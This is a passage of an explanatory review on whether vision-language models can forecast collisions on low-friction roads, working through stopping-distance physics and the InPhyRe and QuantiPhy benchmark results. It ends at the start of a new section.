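# Can vision-language models be trusted to predict collisions and hazards on unfamiliar road surfaces?

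## Why the road surface can change a collision forecast

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text together so that it can connect pictures with words. Engineers have begun to try such models in automated driving. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a model trained on images and text from across the web has general knowledge that a narrower driving model lacks, and may cope better with situations that are rare in driving datasets. An icy bend is one such situation, but it is a hard one because whether a car hits something ahead depends on tyre grip, which often can't be judged from a camera image.

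The term "vision-language model" covers two kinds of model. The first kind scores how well a text fits an image. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers of the same length. Training makes these lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. An engineer can then compare a road photograph with "an icy road" and "a dry road" to see which fits better. CLIP cannot generate text, so it can only rank the sentences it is given.

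The second kind passes the image and a question to a language model, which writes a reply, so it can answer "will this car stop in time?" in a full sentence. Driving research uses both kinds. *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* (2025) reviewed the field and found that many studies used CLIP or related networks to process images, while GPT models were the most common choice for generating text, appearing in 15 studies. The difference matters for predicting collisions because a high CLIP score for "an icy road" only describes the surface, and another method must predict what will happen on it.

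### What a VLM does in a car

The model's least demanding role is to detect hazards. *Vision and Language* (2026) presents a CLIP-based detector that measures the similarity between the camera image and descriptions of danger. This gives a fast warning signal without a separate step to find and classify objects. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) gives the model a more demanding task. The model must name the main hazard in a single image of a road in Bangladesh, tell whether the danger is latent or immediate, estimate its severity and recommend a defensive response.

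A VLM can also provide input to a conventional controller, the program that steers and brakes. In VLM-MPC, which Yang and colleagues use as a baseline, the model sets the desired speed and the gap to the car ahead, and the controller drives the car. In their own design, the model identifies the road surface and a formula sets the car's limits.

The most ambitious role for a VLM is planning the path. Engineers extend the VLM to output driving actions itself, which makes it a vision-language-action model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one way to do this, in which the model generates actions as text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The text is either a command, such as "turn left at the junction", or the numbers that describe a path.

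A mistaken detector may only raise a false alarm, whereas a mistaken planner may steer the car into something, so the same error rate can be tolerable for a detector and unacceptable for a planner. It also matters when the system uses language. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, separates language used in training, in planning on the road, and in explaining a decision afterwards. It recommends judging planners by whether their plans get safer, so a model that writes "icy road, slowing down" should be judged by whether the car slows down.

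In all of these roles the VLM is at most one part of an automated driving system, which is all the hardware and software that drives the car. The system's operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends it to operate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Friction and stopping distance

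A tyre can push against the road only so hard before it slides. The friction coefficient, μ, is the maximum grip force divided by the load on the tyre. On a level road, that load is the mass the tyre carries times g, the acceleration of gravity (about 9.8 m/s²). The braking force is the same mass times the deceleration, so the maximum deceleration is μg, regardless of the car's mass.

Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola, in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, get from there to a braking distance by setting the car's energy of motion equal to the work that friction does in stopping it. That gives v²/(2μg). The car also covers ground before the brakes bite, and the two stretches together make the stopping distance:

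**d = v·t + v²/(2μg)**

Here d is the total distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second when the hazard appears, and t is the reaction time in seconds, from that moment until full braking; μ and g are as above. The formula assumes that the car holds its speed during the reaction time and then brakes as hard as the surface allows.

Typical values of the friction coefficient, μ, vary widely between road surfaces. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola give 0.80 ± 0.10 for dry asphalt and around 0.20 for hard ice, even with studded tyres. Yang and colleagues set μ to 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow in their simulations. *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (Ojala and Alamikkotervo, 2024) uses data from optical sensors along Finnish roads, which can output values from 0.09 to 0.82.

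In this example, a car with a reaction time of 1 s is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped car 60 m ahead. The four values of μ below are illustrative, not measurements of particular roads.

| μ | Braking distance | Total stopping distance | Outcome at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 m | 46 m | stops 14 m short |
| 0.5 | 41 m | 61 m | touches at about 3 m/s |
| 0.3 | 68 m | 88 m | hits at about 13 m/s |
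| 0.1 | 204 m | 224 m | hits at about 18 m/s |

The car travels 20 m during the reaction time, which leaves 40 m for braking. That is enough only if μ is at least about 0.51, so with the same car, speed and gap, the correct forecast changes from "no collision" to "collision" when μ falls below that value. The impact speed also rises as μ falls, from roughly 10 km/h at μ = 0.5 to more than 45 km/h at μ = 0.3. To stop within the same 60 m at μ = 0.1, the car would need to approach at about 10 m/s, half its actual speed.

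An error in μ changes the predicted stopping distance much more on a slippery road than on one with good grip. Using 0.8 when μ is really 0.7 makes the prediction less than 4 m too short, while using 0.2 when it is really 0.1 makes it 102 m too short. A forecaster therefore needs its most accurate estimates of grip on the most slippery roads, where measurements are less reliable. Aurora's *Roadway Friction Modeling* (2023), a report for a partnership of US highway agencies, compared several types of friction sensor and found that they gave similar readings when friction was high but agreed less consistently when it was lower.

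*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes several conditions that can make it harder for a car to stop. Cornering uses grip that the brakes may need, worn or wet brakes lengthen the stop, and gravity works against the brakes when the car is going downhill. It follows that a car with μ = 0.1 cannot slow down at all on a downhill slope of one in ten.

Koopman and colleagues also calculate safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. If both cars can brake well, the gap is about 40 m. If the car behind is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g while the car in front still brakes well, the gap is 695 m. Keeping that gap on a dry summer day would be impractical, so a system cannot assume the worst all year. It has to adjust the gap to the expected grip, which means its safety depends on how accurate that expectation is.

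### When the camera cannot see the loss of grip

Two nearly identical images can require opposite collision forecasts. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola photographed two nearby roads at the same time, in light snow with the surface at about −6 °C. Friction in the wheel tracks was below 0.40 on one road and above 0.60 on the other, because the second road had more salt. In the worked example, the car would need at least 71 m to stop on the first road and would hit the stopped car, but on the second it would need at most 54 m and would stop in time. Salt also softens ice, and a thick layer of soft ice can provide more grip than a thin layer of hard ice, so correctly identifying ice is not enough to determine μ.

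Black ice, the extreme case, is a thin, clear layer that lets the dark road show through. Minnesota's transport department describes it as almost totally transparent in *Watch out for black ice*. It can form when there is moisture on a surface below freezing, whether from rain, melted snow that refreezes or, as the US National Weather Service warns, freezing fog. In *Black Ice*, Medley told personnel at a New Jersey air base that it can look like a dry road or a damp spot, perhaps with a slight glisten. *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites 3,944 black-ice accidents in South Korea between 2019 and 2023, with 95 deaths, a fatality rate about 1.7 times that of traffic accidents in general.

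Snow, slush and standing water are easier because they change how the road looks, so a camera can recover some information about friction. Ojala and Alamikkotervo paired 48,791 images from Finnish roadside cameras with friction sensor readings. They trained several image networks to predict the readings and tested them on camera stations left out of training. The best network's average error was 0.15 on friction values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or about 0.11 in the sensors' original units. If the true μ is 0.5, an error of 0.11 in either direction would put the estimated stopping distance in the example at 53 m or 72 m, which could change whether a collision is forecast.

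Some of that error may come from the labels, because a few sensors were as far as 1.5 km from their camera. But the networks were trained specifically for this task, using images from mast-mounted cameras that had a better view of the road than a car has. Grip also differs within a single image, between a cleared wheel track and the snow beside it, and one number per image can't show that difference.

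Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Current Non-Contact Road Surface Condition Detection Schemes and Technical Challenges* that the usual lidar, cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors detect obstacles but do not measure road friction. Infrared instruments can distinguish water, ice and snow because each absorbs certain wavelengths differently, but one system in their review worked at a range of only 3 to 5 m. A car at 20 m/s covers 5 m in a quarter of a second.

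Of the indirect cues, temperature is the most useful in advance. The Aurora researchers could estimate friction from air, surface and dew-point temperatures together with humidity and the state of the road. Temperature alone is weaker evidence because, as Lee and colleagues note, a thermal camera has trouble telling a frozen surface from one that is merely cold. Location is another cue. Bridge decks lose heat from above and below, and National Geographic's *What is black ice?* adds shaded roads and low-lying stretches where moisture collects. Koopman and colleagues would have the car act on such cues before any ice is visible. It should assume scattered ice after recent rain or snow in freezing weather, and slow down before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, although this means it will often drive slowly over dry bridges.

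Wheel slip is more direct evidence of grip because it comes from the tyres' contact with the road. But Yang and colleagues stress that the resulting estimate describes the surface already under the car, while the forecast depends on the surface over the next 60 m.

Other vehicles can reveal slippery road ahead. A video camera can detect a car sliding in front, and *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) proposes collecting signals from passing vehicles to warn those that follow. However, the friction coefficient varies with tyre type and wear, and ice can be patchy, so one car passing safely does not guarantee that the next will.

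A developer can exclude icy roads from a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to drive, but this protects people only if the system can tell that ice is present or likely.

### Seeing, knowing and using

To make a sound forecast on a slippery road, a model needs three separate abilities. It must identify the surface, either directly from the image or from other cues, and estimate how that surface affects grip. It must then use that estimate in the forecast, predicting a longer stopping distance when the friction coefficient, μ, is lower.

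A VLM may have the first two and lack the third. A generative model will almost certainly say that ice is slippery, since many texts in its training data say so. That answer does not show that the model would change its prediction when it sees a car 60 m from an obstacle on ice. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) illustrates this problem with an imagined model that watches a snowy road, has example videos to learn from and forecasts no crash. It is unclear whether the model took account of the snow or fell back on what it had learned about collisions in general.

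Ordinary accuracy figures often fail to separate the two. Suppose that 95 of 100 test clips show a car stopping safely on a dry road and five show a collision on ice. A model that answers "no collision" every time scores 95% but misses all five collisions.

A more telling test is to change only the road surface, keep the cars, speed and gap fixed, and check whether the forecast changes as the formula predicts. If it does not, the examiner can state the surface in words. If the forecast is then correct, the model probably failed to recognize the surface from the image. If it is still wrong, the examiner can supply μ itself. A model that is given μ = 0.3 and still predicts a safe stop within 60 m has failed to use that value. Better sensors may help a system that cannot detect ice, but they will not help one that fails to use the correct μ.

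## InPhyRe: predicting collisions when the physics changes

When the model in Sreekumar and Boddeti's snowy-road example predicts no crash, it may have learned from the example videos that cars slide further on snow and concluded that this one would still stop in time. Or it may have ignored the videos and relied on its parametric knowledge (what it stored in its weights during training), in which case it gives the same answer but for a dry road.

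Sreekumar and Boddeti built a benchmark called InPhyRe to tell these cases apart. It measures inductive physical reasoning, their term for inferring how objects behave in a new setting from a few worked examples, or exemplars, and then using that to make predictions. The benchmark uses coloured blocks in place of cars, and in place of snow it changes the laws of motion, mostly to ones that hold nowhere in the real world.

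### How the test works

Each test item comes from a video in which a physics program simulates cubes, cylinders and spheres moving on a plain surface. To alter the physics, the researchers override the objects' speeds or directions at the moment of impact. The model gets only the first frame, before anything has collided, and a question such as what will happen to the red cube's velocity when it hits the blue sphere. It picks one of four options, for instance that the velocity increases, decreases, does not change or cannot be determined, so guessing would score about 25%.

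Collisions in the "regular" scenarios follow ordinary mechanics, while most of the "irregular" ones break it. The model gets either no exemplars (zero-shot) or up to three, each a video of a whole collision from the same scenario. In the main runs, each exemplar also includes its question and the correct answer. A model that reasons well from exemplars should do equally well on regular and irregular collisions, because the exemplars always show what happens. The researchers shuffled the options and varied the wording, so copying the letter of an earlier answer would not work. A model could still often answer correctly by repeating what an earlier answer said, because in several scenarios every collision ends the same way.

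In the Wall scenario, an object bounces off a wall. Suppose a cylinder moves towards the wall at 3 m/s and along it at 2 m/s (illustrative speeds). A smooth wall can push only straight outwards, so the cylinder keeps moving along it at 2 m/s. If the collision is also elastic, meaning no energy is lost, the cylinder moves away from the wall at 3 m/s. In the irregular version, the speed along the wall increases, say to 4 m/s, so the correct answer about that motion changes from "no change" to "increases". The first frame doesn't show which law applies.

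| Scenario | What happens in the irregular version |
|---|---|
| Momentum | A moving object hits one of equal mass at rest and carries on at the same velocity |
| Wall | An object speeds up along the wall that it bounces off |
| Rotation | Two objects of equal mass collide head-on and begin to rotate |
| Red momentum | Red objects break the momentum law and all others obey it |
| Red pass-through | Red objects pass through other objects |
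| Size bias | A large, light object bounces off a small, much heavier one |
| Colour change | A moving object takes on the colour and shape of the object it hits |

Size bias breaks no physical law. The researchers included it to see whether models confuse an object's size with its mass.

### Scores when the exemplars include answers

The researchers tested 13 open models with about 1 to 25 billion parameters, from families such as Qwen, Gemma, InternVL and LLaVA. Three scenarios (Momentum, Wall and Size bias) have a regular version, which makes 39 pairings of model and regular scenario. Without exemplars, the models scored above 80% in only six of them. In free-text answers, most models could state the conservation laws but often misapplied them. Gemma 3 4B treated the wall as movable. InternVL3-1B mixed up which of two objects was heavier and then made a mistake about momentum, but still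 reached the right answer because the errors cancelled out.

On the regular version of Wall, eight models scored below 10%, far worse than guessing. The question's wording may explain part of the low scores. One form of the question is just what happens when the object hits the wall, and the models' free-text answers mostly describe the bounce and leave out the motion along the wall. A model that answers about the bounce can pick a wrong option even if it can predict the full motion.

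With three answered exemplars, Qwen2-VL rose from 6.78% to 98.67% on regular Wall. Averaged over the three regular scenarios, Qwen2-VL, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision all passed 98%, and only InternVL3-1B, the smallest model, got worse. But if the wording was the obstacle on Wall, the exemplars may have helped the models understand the question without helping them much with how objects move.

The next table gives the results for irregular collisions. The second column is the number of models that scored even a fraction of a point below their best result under ordinary physics. The last two columns are for Qwen2-VL, the strongest of the 13 models.

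| Irregular scenario | Models that did worse (of 13) | Qwen2-VL, videos with answers | Qwen2-VL, videos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 11 | 94.6% | 3.8% |
| Wall | 5 | 99.8% | 45.5% |
| Rotation | 6 | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| Red momentum | 12 | 97.5% | 2.9% |
| Red pass-through | 13 | 92.6% | 3.0% |
| Size bias | 13 | 15.1% | 7.1% |
| Colour change | 13 | 87.2% | 46.6% |

Sreekumar and Boddeti conclude that almost all the models did significantly worse under altered laws. That fairly describes Size bias and the two red scenarios, but not Wall, where eight of the 13 models did better under the false law than under the true one. Four of the irregular scenarios also have no regular version, so the researchers compared them with regular Momentum, which involves a different question. Some of the drop may therefore only mean that the new question is harder.

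High scores can also be misleading. Several models did well on Rotation, which the researchers traced to a mistake about ordinary physics. When asked about an ordinary head-on collision between two cubes, Qwen2-VL answered that the cubes would rotate around their centre of mass. This is wrong under real physics but happens to match the altered law. Similarly, a model that predicted a skid for every car would score well on a test made up only of icy roads.

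### What the videos contribute

The last column of the table shows results when the exemplars did not include answers. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on Momentum fell from 94.6% to 3.8%. Guessing at random would score about 25%, so Qwen2-VL was probably giving the answer that fits ordinary physics. Most of the other models' accuracy also fell sharply, and adding more videos without answers barely helped.

To keep the models replying with a single letter, the researchers put a randomly chosen option letter after each video. This is a flaw, because a model might take that letter for a real answer. The researchers also ran a small but useful comparison with ten people, who saw one video per scenario (four for the red scenarios) without answers and then answered one question on each. They scored above 90% in many scenarios but struggled with the red ones and with Colour change. They had also heard about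 the research problem beforehand, which may have led them to expect strange physics.

In a different experiment without the random letters, the researchers kept the questions and correct answers in the exemplars but replaced the videos with frames from unrelated ones. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of the combinations of model and scenario, so the high scores with answered exemplars depended very little on the videos. This is language bias, which means answering from the wording of the input while making little use of the image. On Wall, the exemplars state three times that the velocity increases, so a model could answer by finding the option that means the same. The red scenarios need slightly more, but the questions name the objects' colours, so a model can match the word "red" without using the images.

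That result does not prove that the models cannot use video, since the text made the video unnecessary. The researchers therefore also rewrote the Colour change questions so that the models had to get the colour and shape of the object about to be hit from the image instead of the text. Seven of the 13 models lost more than five points. In another run, the researchers showed 12 models every frame of the test video, including the collision and its outcome. Although these frames showed the answer, average accuracy fell by about 14 points on Momentum and 16 on Red momentum. Only Rotation improved, by about one point. The researchers suspect that the extra frames spread the models' attention more thinly, and they found that Gemma 3 12B's final layer gave text roughly ten times as much attention as images.

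Studies of non-physics tasks support the finding about exemplars. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) found that most models scored about the same with ordinary exemplars as with exemplars whose images were blacked out. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) found that models given no exemplars did about equally well on text and image versions of a task, but that models did much worse with image exemplars than with text ones. Some of the weakness may have little to do with learning from examples, since *TwinICL* (2026) found that the gap between images and text remains even when the prompt states the task outright.

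As a possible remedy, *Watch and Learn* (2026) proposes hiding the text labels of randomly chosen exemplars during training, so that the model can learn from those exemplars only through their images.

### Five proprietary models

Sreekumar and Boddeti also tested two GPT and three Gemini models, giving each two exemplars because of limits on prompt length. The table shows percentage accuracy on irregular collisions, with the change from the corresponding regular scenario in brackets.

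| Model | Momentum | Wall | Rotation | Red momentum | Red pass-through | Size bias | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1 (−69.1) | 31.6 (−61.3) | 68.9 (−5.2) | 7.0 (−67.2) | 6.6 (−67.6) | 90.3 (+31.4) | 52.4 (−21.8) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 37.5 (+1.2) | 32.9 (−39.6) | 53.8 (+17.4) | 43.7 (+7.3) | 30.3 (−6.1) | 29.1 (−21.9) | 18.3 (−18.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 (−20.6) | 34.2 (−12.9) | 59.8 (+22.3) | 17.0 (−20.5) | 16.2 (−21.3) | 32.6 (−57.0) | 68.2 (+30.8) |
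| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.5 (−3.6) | 54.8 (−28.4) | 82.7 (+30.6) | 30.1 (−21.9) | 24.8 (−27.3) | 50.8 (−34.7) | 22.3 (−29.8) |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.8 (−21.5) | 98.2 (−0.5) | 94.7 (+2.5) | 15.6 (−76.7) | 10.7 (−81.6) | 87.1 (−9.4) | 98.3 (+6.1) |

Some models did well in scenarios other than Rotation, contrary to the researchers' summary that they fail in all the others. Gemini 2 Flash scored 98.2% on Wall, half a point below its score under ordinary physics, and even higher on Colour change. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.3% on Size bias, well above its score on the regular version. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not generally beat Gemini 2 Flash.

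Gemini 2 Flash did very well on Wall and Rotation, where every exemplar has the same outcome, and very badly on the two red scenarios, where the exemplars show two different laws. A model that copied answers would produce that pattern, and so might one that can learn one new law from exemplars but not two at once. The experiment with unrelated videos would help separate these explanations, but it covered only the 13 open models.

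### Stating the law, or training on it

InPhyRe also tested whether stating the physical law helps models that can't work it out from videos. It used a form of chain-of-thought prompting, adding a statement of the law to each exemplar beside its answer. Most scores rose, and Aria, the largest open model, went from 1.6% to 98.7% on Wall.

The red scenarios were the exception. Qwen2-VL's score on Red momentum fell from 97.5% to 3.1%, and 11 of the 13 models ended below 16%. These models could apply a law that held for everything in the scene, but most failed when it held only for some objects. Winter roads often vary in a similar way, with ice on a bridge deck and wet asphalt before it.

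Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, gave less clear results. The researchers tried it only on InternVL3-1B, with 12 combinations of training settings, and no combination worked well in every scenario. When the best result is picked for each scenario, which makes the method look better than it is, the model reached 93.5% on Wall but only 56.5% on Size bias, and it got slightly worse on Red pass-through.

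Sreekumar and Boddeti say that stating the law in the prompt is impractical because nobody would know it in advance in a new setting. That objection is weaker for roads. Engineers already know how stopping distance depends on speed and the friction coefficient, μ, and could put the formula in every prompt. But they don't know the value of μ on the road ahead.

### Newer models

The models tested in InPhyRe are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current ones. The closest substitute is *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026), a new benchmark that cites InPhyRe. Its simulated scenes alter friction, bounciness, air resistance, the strength or direction of gravity, or a sideways force. The models see frames from the whole video, so they mostly have to recognize what has happened rather than predict it. In one task, for example, they must say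 which physical factor, if any, differs from normal.

The researchers ran every question with the frames in order, with the frames shuffled and with no frames at all. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% with ordered frames, 43.8% with shuffled frames and 36.7% on the text alone. The drop after shuffling is evidence that this model uses the order of the frames, and so some information about motion. Qwen3.8-27B gained much less from the video, scoring 36.5% without it and 43.2% with it. When the physics was altered, its most common response was still the answer that would be right on Earth, even after the researchers moved that answer to a different place in the list. These scores combine friction with the other changes, so they don't measure performance on slippery surfaces separately.

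Still images provide better evidence that exemplars can work. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to contradict patterns that models learn in training. One shows a peacock with three legs, and models often answer that it has two. The researchers gave the models exemplars with answers, such as a dog with five legs. With 16 exemplars, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 points on the edited pictures but by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures.

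Where they could, Wang and colleagues also balanced the exemplars so that each possible answer appeared equally often. Copying is therefore a poor strategy, unlike on Wall, so the gain is better evidence that the models used the image. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained much less than larger ones, and further tests suggested that small models barely used what the exemplars contained. Eleven of InPhyRe's 13 open models are roughly that size or smaller, so its results may understate what larger models can do. Still, counting legs in a picture is very different from forecasting motion, and the exemplars helped little where a model lacked the underlying visual skill.

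### From coloured blocks to icy roads

InPhyRe includes no cars or ice. Its prompts assume a collision and test whether a model can predict what follows, whereas a driver needs to know whether there will be a collision at all. Sreekumar and Boddeti say only that the model in their snowy-road example probably did not take the snow into account.

InPhyRe's strange physics is another reason to be cautious about applying its results to slippery roads, because low friction breaks no physical law. A car on ice follows the same stopping-distance formula as a car on dry asphalt, with a lower friction coefficient, and a model has probably met many descriptions and videos of cars sliding on snow. It might fail to predict that a block speeds up along a wall and still account for a slippery road. Some irregular questions also state that two objects have equal mass and collide elastically, but InPhyRe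 marks the ordinary answer wrong even though it follows from that description.

Sreekumar and Boddeti deliberately chose impossible events. Outsiders can't inspect most models' training data, so a correct forecast on a snowy road might come from similar videos seen in training. A model is much less likely to have seen blocks that break the law of momentum, so a correct answer there has to come from the exemplars. The drawback is that InPhyRe isolates adaptation, while predicting collisions on a snowy road takes both adaptation and recall.

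Size bias largely escapes the objection about strange physics, because its collisions are real ones. It also resembles the problem of ice more closely than any other scenario. The prompt states that one object has more mass than the other, but not how much more, and the outcome depends on the amount. When an object of mass m₁ and speed v hits a resting object of mass m₂ head-on and elastically, their velocities afterwards are:

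**v₁′ = v(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)** and **v₂′ = 2m₁v/(m₁ + m₂)**

Here v₁′ is the velocity of the object that was moving, v₂′ is the velocity of the object it hit, and a negative value means the object bounces back. If the resting object is 1.2 times as heavy as the moving one, it moves off at 0.91v and the first object almost stops. If it is 100 times as heavy, it moves off at only 0.02v and the first object bounces back at 0.98v. A model has to infer from the exemplars which case applies. Similarly, knowing that a road is slippery is not enough to predict whether a car will stop, because that depends on how low μ is.

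All 13 open models did worse on Size bias than on its regular version, by between 14 and 84 points. Even with the law stated in the exemplars, the best of them reached only 61.6%. Disbelief in impossible physics can't explain this failure, which is the strongest reason in InPhyRe to doubt that such models would adjust a forecast to a new value of μ. But GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2 Flash scored 90.3% and 87.1% on the same scenario with two exemplars, so not all models of that generation had this weakness.

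## QuantiPhy and related tests: measuring motion or recalling typical values

InPhyRe's questions ask only which way something changes, such as whether a velocity increases or decreases. To forecast whether a car will stop, a system also needs amounts, such as the closing speed in metres per second. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether VLMs can estimate such amounts from video. They point out that multiple choice hides the size of an error. If a car is 3 m long, answers of 3.1 m and 31 m count as equally wrong. Their benchmark therefore asks for a number and gives partial credit for close answers.

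### From pixels to metres

Each item has a video, usually two or three seconds long, and one known quantity in real units. This is an object's size, or its speed or acceleration at a stated moment. The model must then estimate another size, speed or acceleration in the same scene. A video alone shows lengths only in pixels, so a toy car close to the lens can look the same as a real car further away. The known quantity fixes the scale, γ:

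**γ = known size in metres / size in pixels**

**speed in m/s = γ × speed in pixels per second**

Accelerations and other sizes convert in the same way. If objects move towards or away from the camera, the scale changes with distance, so the prompt also gives the depth.

QuantiPhy has 3,355 questions about 569 videos, which come from computer simulations, laboratory recordings and the internet. The camera stays still and the questions concern rigid objects that mostly move without rotating. Judging motion from a moving car is harder, because everything in the camera's view shifts as the car moves.

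The score is called mean relative accuracy. For each answer, the researchers divide the error by the true value and compare the result with ten tolerances: 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, then 5%. The answer's score is the share of tolerances it meets. An answer that is 45% off meets five of the ten, so a model that was 45% off on every question would score 50%. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a speed estimate 45% too low makes the braking distance about 70% too short.

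The score also penalizes underestimates less than overestimates. An estimate of half the true value scores 0.4, while an estimate of twice that value scores 0. On a road, underestimating the closing speed is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

In late 2025, Li and colleagues tested 21 models. GPT-5.1 scored highest overall, at 53.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 49.6%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 46.0%. People scored 55.6% after watching 18 videos and answering one to three questions on each. The human score is a modest target because people judge by eye, while software that can read exact pixel positions could in principle calculate most answers almost perfectly.

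Most models did better when the scene had several moving objects or a detailed background. Li and colleagues suggest that tiles, windows and road markings help models judge scale. Snow can hide road markings, so a winter road may offer fewer of these cues.

### One car, three versions of the question

In an example from the supplement to *QuantiPhy* (2026), GPT-5.1 was given a video of a yellow car driving across the picture. It was told that the car is 5.67 m long and was asked for the car's width and its speed at 2.0 s. GPT-5.1 ran image-analysis code that measured the car as 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide. This gives a scale of 5.67/135 = 0.042 m per pixel and an estimated width of 58 × 0.042 = 2.44 m. The true width is 2.43 m.

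The researchers then removed the video and asked again. In a third version, they restored the video but multiplied the car's length by 1,000, to 5,670 m, which makes the correct width and speed 1,000 times larger too.

| Version | Speed answered (correct) | Score | Width answered (correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, length 5.67 m | 5.2 m/s (5.07) | 1 | 2.44 m (2.43) | 1 |
| No video, length 5.67 m | 12 m/s (5.07) | 0 | 1.8 m (2.43) | 0.7 |
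| Video, length 5,670 m | 9,655 m/s (5,070) | 0 | 2,268 m (2,430) | 0.9 |

Without the video, GPT-5.1 gave a typical town speed and a typical car width. The width still scored 0.7 because most cars are about that wide, but the speed scored 0 because this car was moving slowly.

GPT-5.1 appears to have used the false length, since 2,268 is exactly 0.4 × 5,670, although the supplement says that it abandoned both the video and the given number. Its displayed notes mention a typical ratio of width to length, so it probably multiplied the false length by a remembered ratio instead of measuring the car. Its speed answer also rose by a factor of more than 1,800, so it wasn't simply repeating an everyday value. On their project page, Li and colleagues describe this item in nearly the opposite way from the supplement, saying that the model often does consistent arithmetic but fails to detect that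 the length is impossible.

A simulated basketball is a clearer case of recall. The ball accelerated at 1.18 m/s², but GPT-5.1 answered 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of gravity on Earth. It then multiplied 9.8 by the time to get a speed of 14.7 m/s, but the true speed was 1.03 m/s. A rate of 1.18 m/s² is also about the maximum braking deceleration of a car on a road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.12. If a model similarly used the deceleration typical of dry asphalt, it would miss the evidence of ice in a video of a car ahead braking hard but barely slowing.

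These examples can't show how often such errors occur. The researchers picked them by hand after running GPT-5.1 several times, and its behaviour varied a lot between runs.

### Removing the video and changing the number

For firmer evidence, Li and colleagues tested both changes on 161 items in which objects stay at a constant distance from the camera. Removing the video left nothing to measure, so any score had to come from the text and what the model learned in training. The other change multiplied the known quantity by ten factors, from 0.001 to 700. A model that measures in pixels and then converts should score about as well as before, while one that recalls typical values should keep giving roughly its original answer.

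| Model | Video, true quantity | No video, true quantity | Video, false quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 46.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.1% | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1% | 37.2% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8% | 36.1% | 14.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5% | 44.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 50.8% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4% | 16.6% | 11.6% |

Six of these seven models kept at least 65% of their score without the video. In Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), the paper's co-first author Puyin Li calls VLMs "very successful guessers". That description is fair, but the video did help the four highest-scoring models, which lost between 13 and 17 points without it. Only GPT-5 did much better without the video. It may have had trouble handling video at all, in which case its scores are weak evidence of how it reasons.

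With false quantities, some models' scores fell less than the paper's text implies. Li and colleagues write that most models' scores fell by 80% and that even the strongest fell by 70%. In their table, GPT-5.1 lost 73% of its score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51% and Qwen3-VL-32B only 32%.

They also write that the answers stayed close to everyday values, but this can't be true of every answer. A model that ignored the false number and always gave the exact answer to the original question would score 0 for nine of the ten factors and 0.1 for the other, or about 1% on average. The models in the table scored between 12% and 34%, so they probably followed the false number on a fair number of items.

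Following the number also doesn't prove that a model used the video, since GPT-5.1 scored 0.9 on the yellow car's width by using a remembered ratio. A model that rejects a car length of 5,670 m may be treating it as an obvious typing error, as a sensible person would. A friction coefficient of 0.1 is unusual but possible, so the same reasoning wouldn't justify ignoring it.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) measures more directly how closely answers follow the given number. For each item, it fits a line to the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of the factor applied to the given number. A slope of 1 means the answer grows in proportion to the given number, and a slope of 0 means the number has no effect. GPT-5.1's answers on the yellow car give slopes of about 0.99 for width and 1.09 for speed. It therefore followed the false length on both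 questions, but its speed was still almost twice the correct value. A slope near 1 is necessary for a sound forecast but not enough to make it accurate.

Li and colleagues also tried guiding the models through the calculation, asking separately for the known quantity in pixels, the scale, the target in pixels and the final answer. Eighteen of the 21 models did worse, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1% to 27.7%. Each step used earlier answers, so a wrong pixel measurement made later answers wrong too, and telling a model the method does not help much if it can't take the measurements.

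*NICE FACT* (2026), which uses the same type of score as *QuantiPhy*, provides some separate evidence that models use the image. It compares the effect of rewording a question with that of adding noise to the pixels. Gemma 3 12B scored 39.3% with reworded questions and 34.2% with noisy images. If it had ignored the images, the noise should have made no difference.

### Does seeing better lead to predicting better?

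Three studies from 2025 tried to find out whether wrong forecasts come from misreading the scene or from reasoning badly about it.

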